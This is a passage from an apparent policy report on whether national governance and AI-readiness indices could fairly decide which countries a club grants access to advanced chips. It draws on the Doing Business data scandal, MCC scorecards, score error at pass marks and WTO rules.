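People disagree about whether tests like these are a fair way to judge a country score. The fullest argument about this concerns the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate countries on six aspects of governance, including the rule of law and control of corruption. The indicators combine surveys of households and firms with expert judgements.

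Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, asked whether the indicators have construct validity, meaning whether they measure governance. This question was more basic than those of earlier critics, who had mostly complained of bias and of scores that were hard to compare. If the indicators measure something else, researchers and policymakers are using the wrong data, and more careful surveys would not fix that.

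Her standard comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1950s needed a way to check tests of personality traits that nobody can observe directly. The definition of the concept should fit a theory (content validity). The measure should correlate with what the theory says it should (convergent validity) and not with what the theory says is unrelated (discriminant validity).

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), who created the indicators, rejected the standard itself in *Response to “What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?”*. They pointed out that scholars have never agreed on what governance is, so requiring agreement first would prevent anyone from measuring it. They added that anyone with a better definition is free to build a rival index and show that it gives different results.

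One criticism of the correlation tests uses a deliberately absurd theory. Suppose someone believes that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt, citing Australia and Austria against Zambia and Zimbabwe. The World Bank's corruption indicator has a correlation of only −0.06 with alphabetical order, so it fails the test of convergent validity. The alphabetical order of the Bank's three-letter country codes, treated as a measure of corruption, has a correlation of 0.85 and passes. The same confirmation bias can affect real research. If researchers think that corruption keeps countries poor, and so choose the corruption measure most closely correlated with income, they will find that corruption goes with poverty whether or not the theory is true.

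This is a strong argument against choosing a measure because it agrees with a doubtful theory, and clubs could easily make that mistake. A government that assumes its allies have strict rules might prefer whichever index ranks them highest, then treat their high scores as proof. The argument also weakens the comparison of three rankings above, which assumes that they measure the same thing and so should agree.

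This objection has much less force against the EU test, because the expectation that Croatia and Ireland should score alike comes from the AI Act, which anyone can read, rather than from a theory about what causes good regulation. Someone could dispute that expectation only by showing that the frontier rules or their enforcement differ between the two countries.

Kaufmann and colleagues also complained that Thomas had found no practical consequence of the indicators' supposed failure. Their data were public, and in three years she had not run the tests herself. That complaint was reasonable for a research tool, but a club that used the readiness index's governance pillar would be much more likely to cut off Croatia's access to chips than Saudi Arabia's. The freedom to publish rival indices would help little, because the club would have to choose one index and, with it, one definition of stringency.

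GSDRC's *The worldwide governance indicators project answering the critics* summarises a more specific version of Thomas's worry about what the indicators measure. Critics charge that the indicators contain halo effects, meaning that raters score a government too highly because of its country's recent growth or general level of development. AI governance indices that depend less on opinion avoid some of this, but including general development among their indicators can produce much the same effect even without biased raters.

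The World Bank has since made fairly modest claims for its indicators. In notes to her article, Thomas quotes a disclaimer that the Bank did not use them to allocate resources or for any other official purpose. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), who describe the revised method in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, call the indicators an early signal of where to look more closely and say they lack the detail to link changes to particular policies. They publish the six scores separately because they think a single overall score would be too broad to interpret. They recommend a detailed country study for judging a specific reform, and a new frontier AI law would be such a reform.

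## How states raise a score without changing the rules that matter

A club that exchanged chips and market access for a good score would give every applicant a reason to tamper with the score. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *The demise of Doing Business* (Beck 2021) quotes this warning and Marilyn Strathern's better-known version from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are known as Goodhart's law.

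For example, as long as countries gain nothing from having a national AI strategy, the governments that write one are mostly those that care about AI policy, so a strategy is weak evidence of other activity, perhaps including regulation. If having a strategy helps to secure a supply of chips, governments that don't care about AI policy will write one too, and the people scoring the index will learn very little from it.

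Governments will put more effort into raising a score without changing the rules when the reward is larger. A government may issue a press release to gain a few places in a ranking, but it could assign a permanent team of officials and send its head of state if a club of countries used the score to decide who gets access to advanced chips. The applicants with the most to gain would include some that the club most needs to examine, such as large chip importers without a frontier safety regime.

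### Cheap points

An easy way to gain points is to publish documents, such as a national strategy, which carried a lot of weight in the 2024 readiness index. A few officials can write one within months without requiring anything of any company. The *Global Index for AI Safety* also gives credit for signatures, which take even less work.

A government can also found an institute and give it no power to demand access to a model or delay a release. Argentina's security unit shows how much such a body might add to a score, although nobody has suggested that Argentina created it for that purpose. Passing a law and not enforcing it takes more effort, because the law has to get through parliament, but it can raise the score on any index that codes legal texts.

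States can also influence what the coders see without changing policy. A ministry can send coders a summary that omits a law's exemptions, or pressure the local lawyers who answer the coders' questionnaires. Ministries often know their own rules best, so it is reasonable for them to send evidence, but they have little reason to volunteer any that would lower their score.

Finally, a government can lobby for a different method or press the publisher for a different result. For example, it might argue, perhaps sincerely, that voluntary codes should count as much as statutes. Such arguments are hard to police because index makers need to hear about their mistakes.

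### Ten indicators and three ways of combining them

Suppose an index has ten equally weighted indicators and a country scores 30 on all of them. Its government lifts four to 100 by publishing strategies and signing declarations. The other six, which cover things like inspections and powers to stop a release, stay at 30. The average is now

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 6 \times 30}{10} = 58$$

and if the pass mark is 55, the country qualifies. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

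$$\left(100^4 \times 30^6\right)^{1/10} \approx 49$$

The country now fails. It also fails if the club looks only at the lowest indicator, which is still 30.

| Way of combining | Score before | Score after | Indicators the country must lift to 100 to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 | 58 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 49 | 6 |
| Lowest indicator | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The average lets a high score on one indicator fully offset a low score on another, so 70 extra points for a strategy make up for 70 missing points on inspections. The geometric mean allows less offsetting because it responds to proportional changes. Doubling a score from 10 to 20 helps as much as doubling it from 50 to 100, so a government gains more per point by improving its weakest areas. Using the lowest indicator as the overall score allows no offsetting.

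The difference is greatest if one of the six neglected indicators is enforcement and its score falls to zero. The average drops to 55, which still meets the pass mark, but the geometric mean drops to zero, as Hofmann's definition of stringency would require.

A club could therefore make easy points less useful by choosing a different formula. But if only the lowest indicator counts, one coding mistake can decide the result, and a government gets no credit for improving anything else. Changing the formula also helps only if documents alone can't raise every indicator. A country that could raise all ten to 100 on paper would score 100 by any of the three methods.

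### How governments responded to Doing Business

The World Bank has seen governments pursue a regulatory score. From 2005 it ranked countries in *Doing Business*, an annual report on how easy their regulations made it for a local firm to operate. Lawyers, accountants and other experts estimated the time and money a hypothetical firm would need to start up, get a building permit, pay its taxes and so on. Countries with fewer and cheaper requirements generally ranked higher. A US aid agency used some of the indicators when awarding its funds, but otherwise the reward for governments was mostly publicity and the hope of foreign investment.

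The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking changed policy in many countries. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that 51 countries had committees that used its indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. They rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13.

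Countries with committees rose about 1.03 places for each reform, compared with 0.55 for the rest. The two groups had similar initial ranks and incomes, so the committees probably chose the reforms that the formula rewarded most. They may instead have carried out bigger reforms, which a simple count would miss.

It is harder to show that the ranking itself caused reform, because the Bank had published ratings for several years before it ranked every country. Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in the trend when the full ranking appeared. The cost of starting a business and the number of procedures fell slightly faster afterwards, but the waiting time and the minimum capital requirement showed no clear break.

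Governments at least had reason to think that investors paid attention. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country. Those who were also told it ranked 30th were more willing to recommend investing there than those told it ranked 130th, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. The bad rank clearly lowered willingness compared with no rank, while the good rank made no significant difference. If the same holds for a club, governments would mainly want to avoid failing.

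In India, Narendra Modi made the ranking part of his government's programme, with a target of 50th place and later 30th. A government department published 46 proposals that followed the Bank's indicators almost exactly, and officials lobbied the Bank's team for a better score. India climbed from 130th to 100th in one year. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019) note in *Doing business in a deals world* that the rise is much smaller if one uses the same method for both years.

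Russia's rise in the ranking was larger but seems to reflect less real improvement. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise the country's rank by about 100 places, and it went from 125th in 2010 to 28th in 2019. Over roughly the same period, the number of new firms fell and business failures rose, according to *Manipulation of the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index* (Shmulyan, 2021). Sanctions and low oil prices could explain much of that, so it doesn't prove that the reforms were useless. But Russia's biggest gains included electricity connections and cross-border trade, which only 2% and 3% of surveyed businesspeople had named as their main obstacle. The ranking did not cover corruption, which was among the top five obstacles.

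Many governments also paid for help raising their scores. The political economist André Broome describes projects in which the US government hired consultancies to improve business regulation in developing countries. One project in Kosovo had a top-40 rank as a core objective, which Kosovo achieved. The World Bank itself sold advice on improving the indicators it scored.

### The rules on paper and what firms experienced

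A better rank did not reliably mean that firms had an easier time. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the experts' estimates with what firms reported in the World Bank's own surveys and found little or no correlation across countries. Under the official rules, a construction permit in India took about 180 days in 2014, but firms that got one reported waiting 33 days on average, with some waiting one day and others a year.

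Where the state is weak, a firm's treatment depends less on the written rules than on the deals it can make through connections, bribes and its choice of middleman. Reforming the rules may then change little. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* describes a country that thoroughly simplified its construction permits, but where firms still had to meet an official who expected a bribe. The Bank's evaluators add that the Doing Business index often gave governments credit for issuing a law before anyone had carried it out.

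The same evaluators found that the index's figures for the time to get a construction permit and the time to get electricity had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.10 with firms' reports. But the overall score had a correlation of 0.77 with a survey of how burdensome managers found regulation. A composite score can apparently be a reasonable guide to the general climate even if its components are poor guides to what happens. That would help an investor more than a club that needs to know whether a regulator actually checks safety tests.

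*Doing Business* rewarded lighter rules, whereas an index of AI stringency would reward heavier ones, which may be riskier. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that in African countries the gap between law and practice grows with the formal burden of regulation. Kar and colleagues found that in the least capable states, more firms get very quick approvals where rules are stricter, which suggests that officials are approving them without applying the rules. If AI regulation works similarly, a weak state that copied the strictest foreign law to gain points could end up with less compliance than under a simpler law. Frontier developers are few and conspicuous, so they may be easier to supervise than thousands of construction firms, but they are also richer and better connected.

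### The altered data

In December 2020, after staff complaints and an audit, the World Bank corrected two editions of its Doing Business report. ThePrint listed the main changes. China should have fallen to 85th in the 2018 edition instead of staying at 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved country, and Azerbaijan should have been among the ten most improved. The United Arab Emirates' score was also wrong.

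The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate how this had happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes how the China figures changed in October 2017, while the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Senior Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the country's rank. When a draft showed China falling to 85th, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to try adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected that for political reasons. The team then considered using only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but this would have raised other countries' scores too.

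Finally, a few team leaders looked for individual data points that someone could reasonably question. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights and taxes. For legal rights, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans, whose effect experts already disputed. No other country had a similar law, so the change would not affect other countries' scores. The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places. According to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*, about 490,000 data points went into the ranking each year.

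An AI index would offer many similar opportunities for biased scoring. Competent lawyers often disagree about whether a statute requires independent testing or merely allows a regulator to ask for it. A scorer under pressure could resolve each doubt in favour of an important country and defend every decision separately.

According to Machen and colleagues, the changes to the 2020 edition came from Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business*. He wanted Jordan off the top of the list of most improved countries. When a check showed that Jordan's data were correct, the team instead raised the score of Saudi Arabia, a large customer for the Bank's advice. The team also changed the data for the Emirates, which had a similar tax system, but this did not affect their rank.

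Azerbaijan, by contrast, was denied credit for some of its reforms. Djankov suspected its government of influencing the experts who supplied the data. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway and maintained that this was correct. The Bank had no written procedure for such cases, so staff could not point to a rule he had broken. Gaming can therefore also hurt countries with genuine reforms, because a publisher that expects governments to cheat may not give them credit.

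The South China Morning Post's *World Bank review finds 'pattern of government interference' in scrapped 'Doing Business'* reports that Georgieva strongly denied the investigators' findings, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, cleared her of playing an improper role. Djankov denied revising the 2018 edition, but the investigators did not find him credible. They found no evidence that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and wrote that their review did not imply improper conduct by Chinese or any other officials, who had a legitimate interest in their countries' ranks. On their account, the Bank's managers altered the data after governments had done no more than complain.

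A separate panel of academics (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021) wrote in *Doing Business* that some countries reportedly adjusted minor technicalities that raised their rank with little effort, and that in extreme cases governments pressed World Bank staff or outside contributors to change scores. *External review finds deeper rot in World Bank 'Doing Business' rankings* adds that Bank staff named several countries where they believed officials had told contributors how to respond. The panel recommended dropping the overall ranking and keeping the separate indicators. In September 2021 the World Bank (2021) discontinued the *Doing Business* report and began work on a replacement.

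Beck doubts that better internal barriers would have been enough, because the governments that the Bank ranks also own it. A club would have the same problem, because its secretariat would score the states that fund it, and the most valuable members would be in the best position to complain. An outside publisher might be more independent if governments were not its customers.

### Attention to AI rankings is not yet gaming

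Nobody has documented anything comparable for an AI index, but governments certainly notice the rankings. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th to 60th in the Government AI Readiness Index, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia's Leader in AI Readiness*. A year earlier, The Tashkent Times had celebrated Uzbekistan's top place in Central Asia and reported that the country had just formalised its AI strategy. Neither is evidence of gaming, because ministries normally announce good results and Uzbekistan was developing its strategy before the year it appeared.

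Egypt's result resembles the ten-indicator example. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that the country scored 100 for policy capacity, level with Britain, Australia and Serbia, but only 57.5 overall. Policy capacity covers having a clear national vision, assigning resources to it and cooperating internationally. If the six pillars count equally, Egypt averaged 49 on the other five. This shows that a government can reach the top of one pillar while scoring much lower on the others, but not that Egypt wrote its strategy for the index.

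Some of these gains may not be real. Egypt climbed 14 places while its score rose by 1.9 points, and part of the climb may come from the index's change of method in 2025. The Center for Global Development describes how changes of method also made Chile's rank in *Doing Business* fall, recover and fall again, with almost no change in the country's laws or policies.

A rank target puts more pressure on officials than publicity does, because they then have to reach the rank. Levy Yeyati reports that Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy aims to place the country in the top 15 for AI and the top 10 in an open data index. He calls the wider pattern "investing for the index". His example is Latin American governments that published AI strategies, often in English, to be more visible to index makers, though they had hardly any budget to carry them out. He describes this evidence as anecdotal, and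 governments may publish in English for other reasons, such as attracting investors. If he is right, these governments published strategies to impress index makers when the only reward was a higher ranking.

Index publishers also have interests of their own. In the report by Iida and colleagues, the chief executive of Oxford Insights writes that the firm has helped many governments work out how AI might serve their priorities. The World Bank was in a similar position when it scored governments and advised them. This is not evidence that the consultancy's work has affected any score, and people who advise governments probably understand them better. But if access to chips depended on the index, its publisher could not sensibly keep scored governments as clients.

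### When teaching to the test works

Schools face the same complaint, and defenders of testing reasonably reply that teaching to the test is fine if the test is good. Someone who learns to drive purely to pass the driving test can still drive. Similarly, a club might be happy for governments to try to raise its score if they could do so only by regulating frontier developers properly.

*Doing Business* offers some support for this. The World Bank's evaluators found that governments often kept the committees they had created for the ranking and used them for reforms that earned no points. Morocco's committee moved on to new topics and to regional government. Indonesia amended more than 70 laws and went well beyond the indicators. Low ranks also got leaders' attention when more accurate surveys of firms had not. Afghanistan, by contrast, never went beyond the indicators, and India first improved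 simple procedures and made much less progress on its slow courts.

An unenforced law can still become useful. A later government or a court may decide to apply it, and officials may find it easier to enforce an existing statute than to get a new one through parliament. A patient club could count such a law as progress, but it should not treat the country as strict in the meantime.

Whether pursuing a higher score leads a country to regulate depends partly on how many points it can earn cheaply. The country in the earlier example, with ten indicators at 30, needs to raise its average by 25 points to pass. Suppose each point on the average costs $1 million to earn with documents and $10 million to earn by regulating. Documents can add up to 28 points, so the government will pass for $25 million without regulating anyone. Increasing the value of membership from $50 million to $50 billion would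 not change that.

Now suppose the club replaces some indicators, so that documents can raise the average by only 15 points. The other 10 must come from regulation, and passing costs

$$15 \times 1 + 10 \times 10 = 115$$

million dollars. Any government that values membership at more than that has a reason to regulate. A larger reward now brings in more real regulation, unless leaning on the publisher is cheaper, in which case it brings in more of that.

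The test also has to cover most of what matters, or governments will move staff and money away from whatever it omits. And someone has to check what governments do rather than what their documents say. For frontier AI, this might mean confirming that a regulator's own staff had tested a model before its release, which would be hard to fake with a strategy document. Most applicants, however, would have no frontier developer to inspect, so an assessor could mainly examine their laws and institutions, which are also the easiest things to create for show.

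## What happens when a noisy score meets a pass mark

Even if no government gamed an index, its scores would contain errors. Coders misread statutes, data go missing, and reasonable people choose different weights. These errors rarely do much harm in a published ranking. If a country deserves 62 points and gets 58, readers think slightly too little of it. But a club would use the score as a gate, granting or refusing a benefit depending on whether the score passes a set mark. If the pass mark were 60, the same four-point error could cut off the country's supply of chips.

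### How often a gate makes the wrong decision

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the scores have a standard error of 4, so that about two-thirds of them fall within 4 points of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve, a country with a true score of 58 passes whenever error adds at least 2 points, which is half a standard error:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P\left(Z > \frac{60-58}{4}\right) = P(Z > 0.5) \approx 0.31$$

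Here $Z$ is the error measured in standard errors. A country with a true score of 62 fails equally often. The pass mark is therefore unreliable for countries close to it, but mistakes become rare further away, and a country with a true score of 50 passes less than 1% of the time.

Repeating the test every year can make this worse. If the errors were independent from year to year, the country at 62 would have only a 16% chance of passing five years in a row. But many errors would persist, because a coder who misreads a statute once may well misread it again, so a mistake could keep the country out for years.

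Raising the pass mark reduces wrongful admissions but increases wrongful exclusions. With a pass mark of 64, the country at 58 passes only 7% of the time, but the country at 62 fails 69% of the time. A club that fears lax members much more than wrongful exclusions might accept that.

The club could reduce both errors by having a panel review each country that scores near the mark, and using the score alone to decide the rest. The table shows the results for a country at 58 or 62.

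| Rule | Score alone decides wrongly | Goes to review | Wrong in total, if reviewers are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mark at 60 | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| Review from 56 to 64 | 7% | 62% | 13% |
| Review from 52 to 68 | 1% | 93% | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from the narrower band. With the wider one, reviewers decide almost every case for these two countries, so the club is running an audit and barely using the score. With the narrower band, reviewers have to be right at least 61% of the time, or the club makes more mistakes than it would without them. Officials who want to admit an ally might not be that accurate.

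The workload seems manageable. In the readiness index of Iida and colleagues, 17 of 195 countries have governance scores between 56 and 64.

### How large the errors are

The standard error of 4 is invented, but corrections to the readiness index give some idea of real errors. Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December 2025, then withdrew the scores as incorrect and reissued the index in January 2026. The Philippine reporter Beatriz Marie D. Cruz had already reported on the first version, so some of the old ranks are still available.

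| Country | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 8 |
| South Korea | 8 | 5 |
| Taiwan | 26 | 31 |
| Indonesia | 42 | 46 |
| Philippines | 49 | 43 |
| Vietnam | 57 | 45 |
| Mongolia | 100 | 94 |

Most of the changes were small. The 17 Asian countries that Cruz lists moved by three places on average, and four did not move. But a club that admitted the top 45 countries would have included Indonesia but excluded the Philippines and Vietnam in December, then included the Philippines and Vietnam and excluded Indonesia in January.

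Scores for single pillars could change much more. The Philippines' governance score rose from 70.84 to 83.34, although its scores for policy capacity and public sector adoption stayed the same. The country would have failed any governance pass mark between 71 and 83 in December and met it a month later.

Oxford Insights deserves credit for correcting the index quickly and publishing the full data. Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues (2023) also made minor corrections to the *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* two weeks after its first version. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated 40th place in *+14 spots in a year* (2025), and the country's move to 41st in the reissue did no harm. But a club that had admitted a country on a wrong score would have to decide whether to expel it, perhaps after companies had signed contracts for chips.

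Changes of method can move countries further than corrections do. China rose 15 places from 23rd in the 2024 edition, but by then the index covered a broader question and used 69 indicators, up from 40 according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. We can't tell from the two published ranks how much of the rise was real progress. Iida and colleagues plan to refine the method again for 2026, which is good practice for a research project. But a club would at least have to score every country by both methods for a year, so that no country lost access merely because the method had changed.

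In *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings* (2012), Høyland, Moene and Willumsen estimated the uncertainty in the *Doing Business* ranks by treating the indicators as imperfect signals of an unobserved underlying quality. They argue that such rankings exaggerate differences between mostly similar countries. This uncertainty existed before anyone altered the data, so even with unaltered data, *Doing Business* would have been a poor way to decide which countries in the middle should pass.

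An index can publish its uncertainty alongside its ranks. The *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the index 5,000 times with different weights, formulas and ways of handling missing data. For 85 of 139 economies, the middle 90% of ranks spanned fewer than 10 places. For seven economies, it spanned more than 20, including 33 for Brunei.

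These intervals cover only the uncertainty from choices of method. The audit assumes that the data are free of errors, so it would not have caught a mistake like the one in the Philippines' governance score, and the real uncertainty is larger. The audit also showed one way to reduce uncertainty. Until 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals wider than 20 places, and the number fell after the index began to require at least 66% of the data for each of its two halves. An AI club could set a similar minimum, but it would need another way to assess countries with too little data.

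### Aid by scorecard

The United States has used something close to a pass mark on scores for two decades. Congress created the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) in 2004 to give grants, called compacts, to relatively well-governed poor countries. Compacts are usually worth $100 million to $700 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2025).

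MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the current rules. A country must pass at least 11 of 22 third-party indicators, on subjects ranging from girls' education to trade policy. It must also clear two "hard hurdles" by passing the personal freedom indicator and the indicator for either control of corruption or government accountability. No other result can offset failing a hard hurdle.

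On most MCC indicators, a country passes if it scores above the median of its income group. This is fair to poor countries, but about half of each group must fail each of these indicators, however good their policies are. A country can also start failing because others improved, or because its income rose above $2,155 a head and moved it into a richer group. Personal freedom, government accountability and inflation have fixed pass marks, which would suit a club better.

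Counting passes makes the gate less sensitive to error. Suppose a country deserves 12 passes, but four of those passes and four of its fails are close to the mark. Each of these eight results has a 31% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the country still gets at least 11 passes about 88% of the time, because the mistakes partly cancel out. They can't cancel out on a hard hurdle such as personal freedom. If the country is equally close to the mark there, it wrongly fails the whole scorecard 31% of the time on that indicator alone.

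Liberia is a real example of a narrow pass. allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026) reports that it passed 12 of the 22 indicators, one more than the minimum, as well as both hurdles. Failing two more indicators would have put it below the minimum.

Until the 2026 scorecards, every country had to pass the corruption indicator. According to the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC’s New Scorecards*, development experts had long objected to relying so heavily on "relatively fuzzy data" from perception surveys. Countries can now pass either of two indicators, which reduces the harm from one bad measurement. If each result has a 31% chance of being wrong, a country just above both marks now fails the hurdle about 10% of the time, down from 31%. But a country just below both marks now passes 52% of the time, up from 31%. *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes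 country selection criteria* (Saldinger, 2025) describes the changes as a loosening of the criteria, notably on corruption.

### What MCC's board adds to the score

Passing the scorecard does not guarantee a grant. MCC's board makes the final choice, and MCC says that even the best data have gaps, arrive late and lack detail. When a country passes only one of the two indicators in the corruption and accountability hurdle, the board looks into why the country failed the other. Still, the Center for Global Development notes that the vast majority of countries chosen for compacts had passed the scorecard. Countries that narrowly miss the requirements can get a smaller "threshold programme", generally worth tens of millions of dollars.

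The same discretion lets the board, chaired by the Secretary of State, weigh matters unrelated to governance, such as foreign policy and opportunities for American business. In December 2025 it chose Ecuador for a possible compact. MCC's *Report on the Selection of Eligible Countries for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) cites Ecuador's strong scorecard, but also the chance to show American commitment to partnerships in the Western Hemisphere. An AI club's board could likewise use its discretion to correct a coding error or to admit a strategic ally with weak rules. Publishing its reasons would at least let outsiders see which it had done.

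Some evidence suggests that the scorecard changes policy. Johnson and Zajonc's *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006) found that, after allowing for general trends, potential recipients improved 25% more indicators once MCC existed. Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher's *Does conditionality work?* (2012), which looked only at corruption, found a strong response right after MCC was announced. The response weakened as countries became less sure when they would get money and how much. Both studies compare potential recipients with countries that could not qualify, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the effect.

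Officials give similar accounts. Bell, a former American official who served in Côte d'Ivoire, credits the scorecard with helping that country reform, and says senior Ivorian leaders told him so. Liberia's finance ministry has an MCC Eligibility Office, which held a four-day retreat in October 2026 on how to get from the scorecard to a compact, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026). Such an office could promote real reform or a search for easy points, as the *Doing Business* committees did.

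The reward has become less certain. Michigan Public's *DOGE dismantling foreign aid agency started by George W. Bush* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had ordered major cuts at MCC. The agency survived the administration's review of foreign aid, but Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation will survive, but many programs might not* reported that more than half of its programmes faced cancellation. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), MCC requests $609 million, compared with the $930 million Congress provided for 2024, and proposes cancelling $385 million left from earlier years.

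MCC is still selecting countries. Its *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists 91 candidates, plus 13 countries that American law bars from aid whatever their scores. If Öhler and colleagues are right about uncertainty, the cuts have probably weakened the incentive to reform. An AI club would weaken its own incentive in the same way if its members kept changing their chip export policies.

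### Risk classes for deforestation

The EU attaches much smaller consequences to its country classes. Its deforestation regulation of 2023 bans the sale of cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy, wood and many products made from them if they come from land deforested after 2020. The European Commission puts each country into a low, standard or high risk class. Each year, national authorities must check at least 1% of the companies that source from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. Companies buying only from low-risk countries can skip the risk assessment, but still have to trace the goods to the plot of land they came from.

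The Commission must base the classes mainly on the rate of deforestation and forest degradation, the expansion of farmland for these commodities, and trends in their production. It may also consider a country's laws and enforcement, information from governments and campaigners, and international sanctions.

The first list came out in May 2025. The Commission classed only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high risk, because of sanctions rather than forest statistics. It classed 140 countries as low risk and the rest, including Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, as standard risk.

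Malaysia complained that the Commission had used old forest data and said it should be classed as low risk. Environmental groups objected that countries with heavy forest loss had been left out of the high-risk class. In July 2025 the European Parliament voted 373 to 289 to object to the list, but the vote was not binding. In December 2025 the EU postponed the regulation for the second time, until 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. The classes have therefore not yet affected any required checks.

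Even so, this model suits a noisy score better than a simple gate does. If the Commission wrongly puts a low-risk country in the standard class, its exporters' customers face more paperwork and a 3% chance of a check instead of 1%. Those customers can still sell the goods if they show that the land was not recently deforested. An AI club could similarly use a score to decide how often to inspect a country, then use the inspection results to decide whether the country gets access. This would work less well for chips and models than for coffee if the club feared that one unsafe developer could do severe damage before the next inspection.

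### Whether trade law would allow a purely numerical test

Both schemes take much of their data from outside bodies, which makes it harder for officials to adjust a score to favour a friendly country. Both also leave room for judgement and give countries some chance to respond. MCC invites public comments on its method for 30 days each year, and the Commission must notify a country and consider its reply before changing its classification. Neither process lets a country formally appeal its score. A country might be able to sue the Commission, since the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions. It would have to show that the classification directly affected it.

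A chance to respond also matters under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Members generally must treat similar goods from all other members equally and may not ban imports or exports. Exceptions cover measures such as those that protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same conditions.

The closest precedent is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the scheme, partly because American officials effectively required other countries to copy the US programme whatever their own conditions, and gave rejected countries no hearing or written reasons. In 2001 it accepted a revised scheme under which countries could be certified if their own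 programmes were comparably effective. An AI club that rejected a country for scoring 59, without considering whether the country's different rules worked equally well, would repeat much of the original mistake.

A numerical pass mark can be legal under WTO rules. The EU phases out support for biofuels from any crop if more than 10% of the crop's recent expansion was onto carbon-rich land. By the EU's figures, the share was 45% for palm oil and 8% for soy. Malaysia challenged the policy, and in 2024 a WTO panel broadly accepted its aim but found that the EU had run it in an unjustifiably discriminatory way, partly because the EU had not reviewed the data in time. A club could therefore probably use a numerical mark if it kept the data current and let countries show that their scores were wrong. For AI services, a separate WTO agreement requires members that recognise some countries' standards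 to give other countries an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too.

These rules are weakly enforced at present. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing. The club could also invoke the exception for essential security interests, which governments commonly use to defend controls on chip exports. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that panels can review such claims, though it left governments wide latitude. The club could more easily justify using the exception against a military rival than against a friendly country that had missed the pass mark by one point.

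## What a measure of frontier safety stringency would have to contain

Existing indices don't measure what a state would make a frontier developer do, because none was designed to. A fairer test of whether an index can measure this is to design one for the purpose, apply it to real laws and see where it fails.

### One developer and one model

Coders could adapt the OECD's standard-plant method to AI by fixing a reference case and recording what each jurisdiction's law obliges the company in it to do. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The company's own tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff use the model for their own research for three months, and then the company sells access to the public. The company has its headquarters in the jurisdiction being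 coded and sells the model there.

In this case, the developer's revenue determines how severe a given fine is, and the three months of internal use test whether the law applies before release. The location of the headquarters matters because some laws cover foreign developers and others don't, which is a separate question from how strict the laws are.

The amount of training computation matters most. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer of a reference model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have all the EU duties but none of the main duties in the other three jurisdictions. A club would therefore need at least two reference cases and a rule for which one takes precedence.

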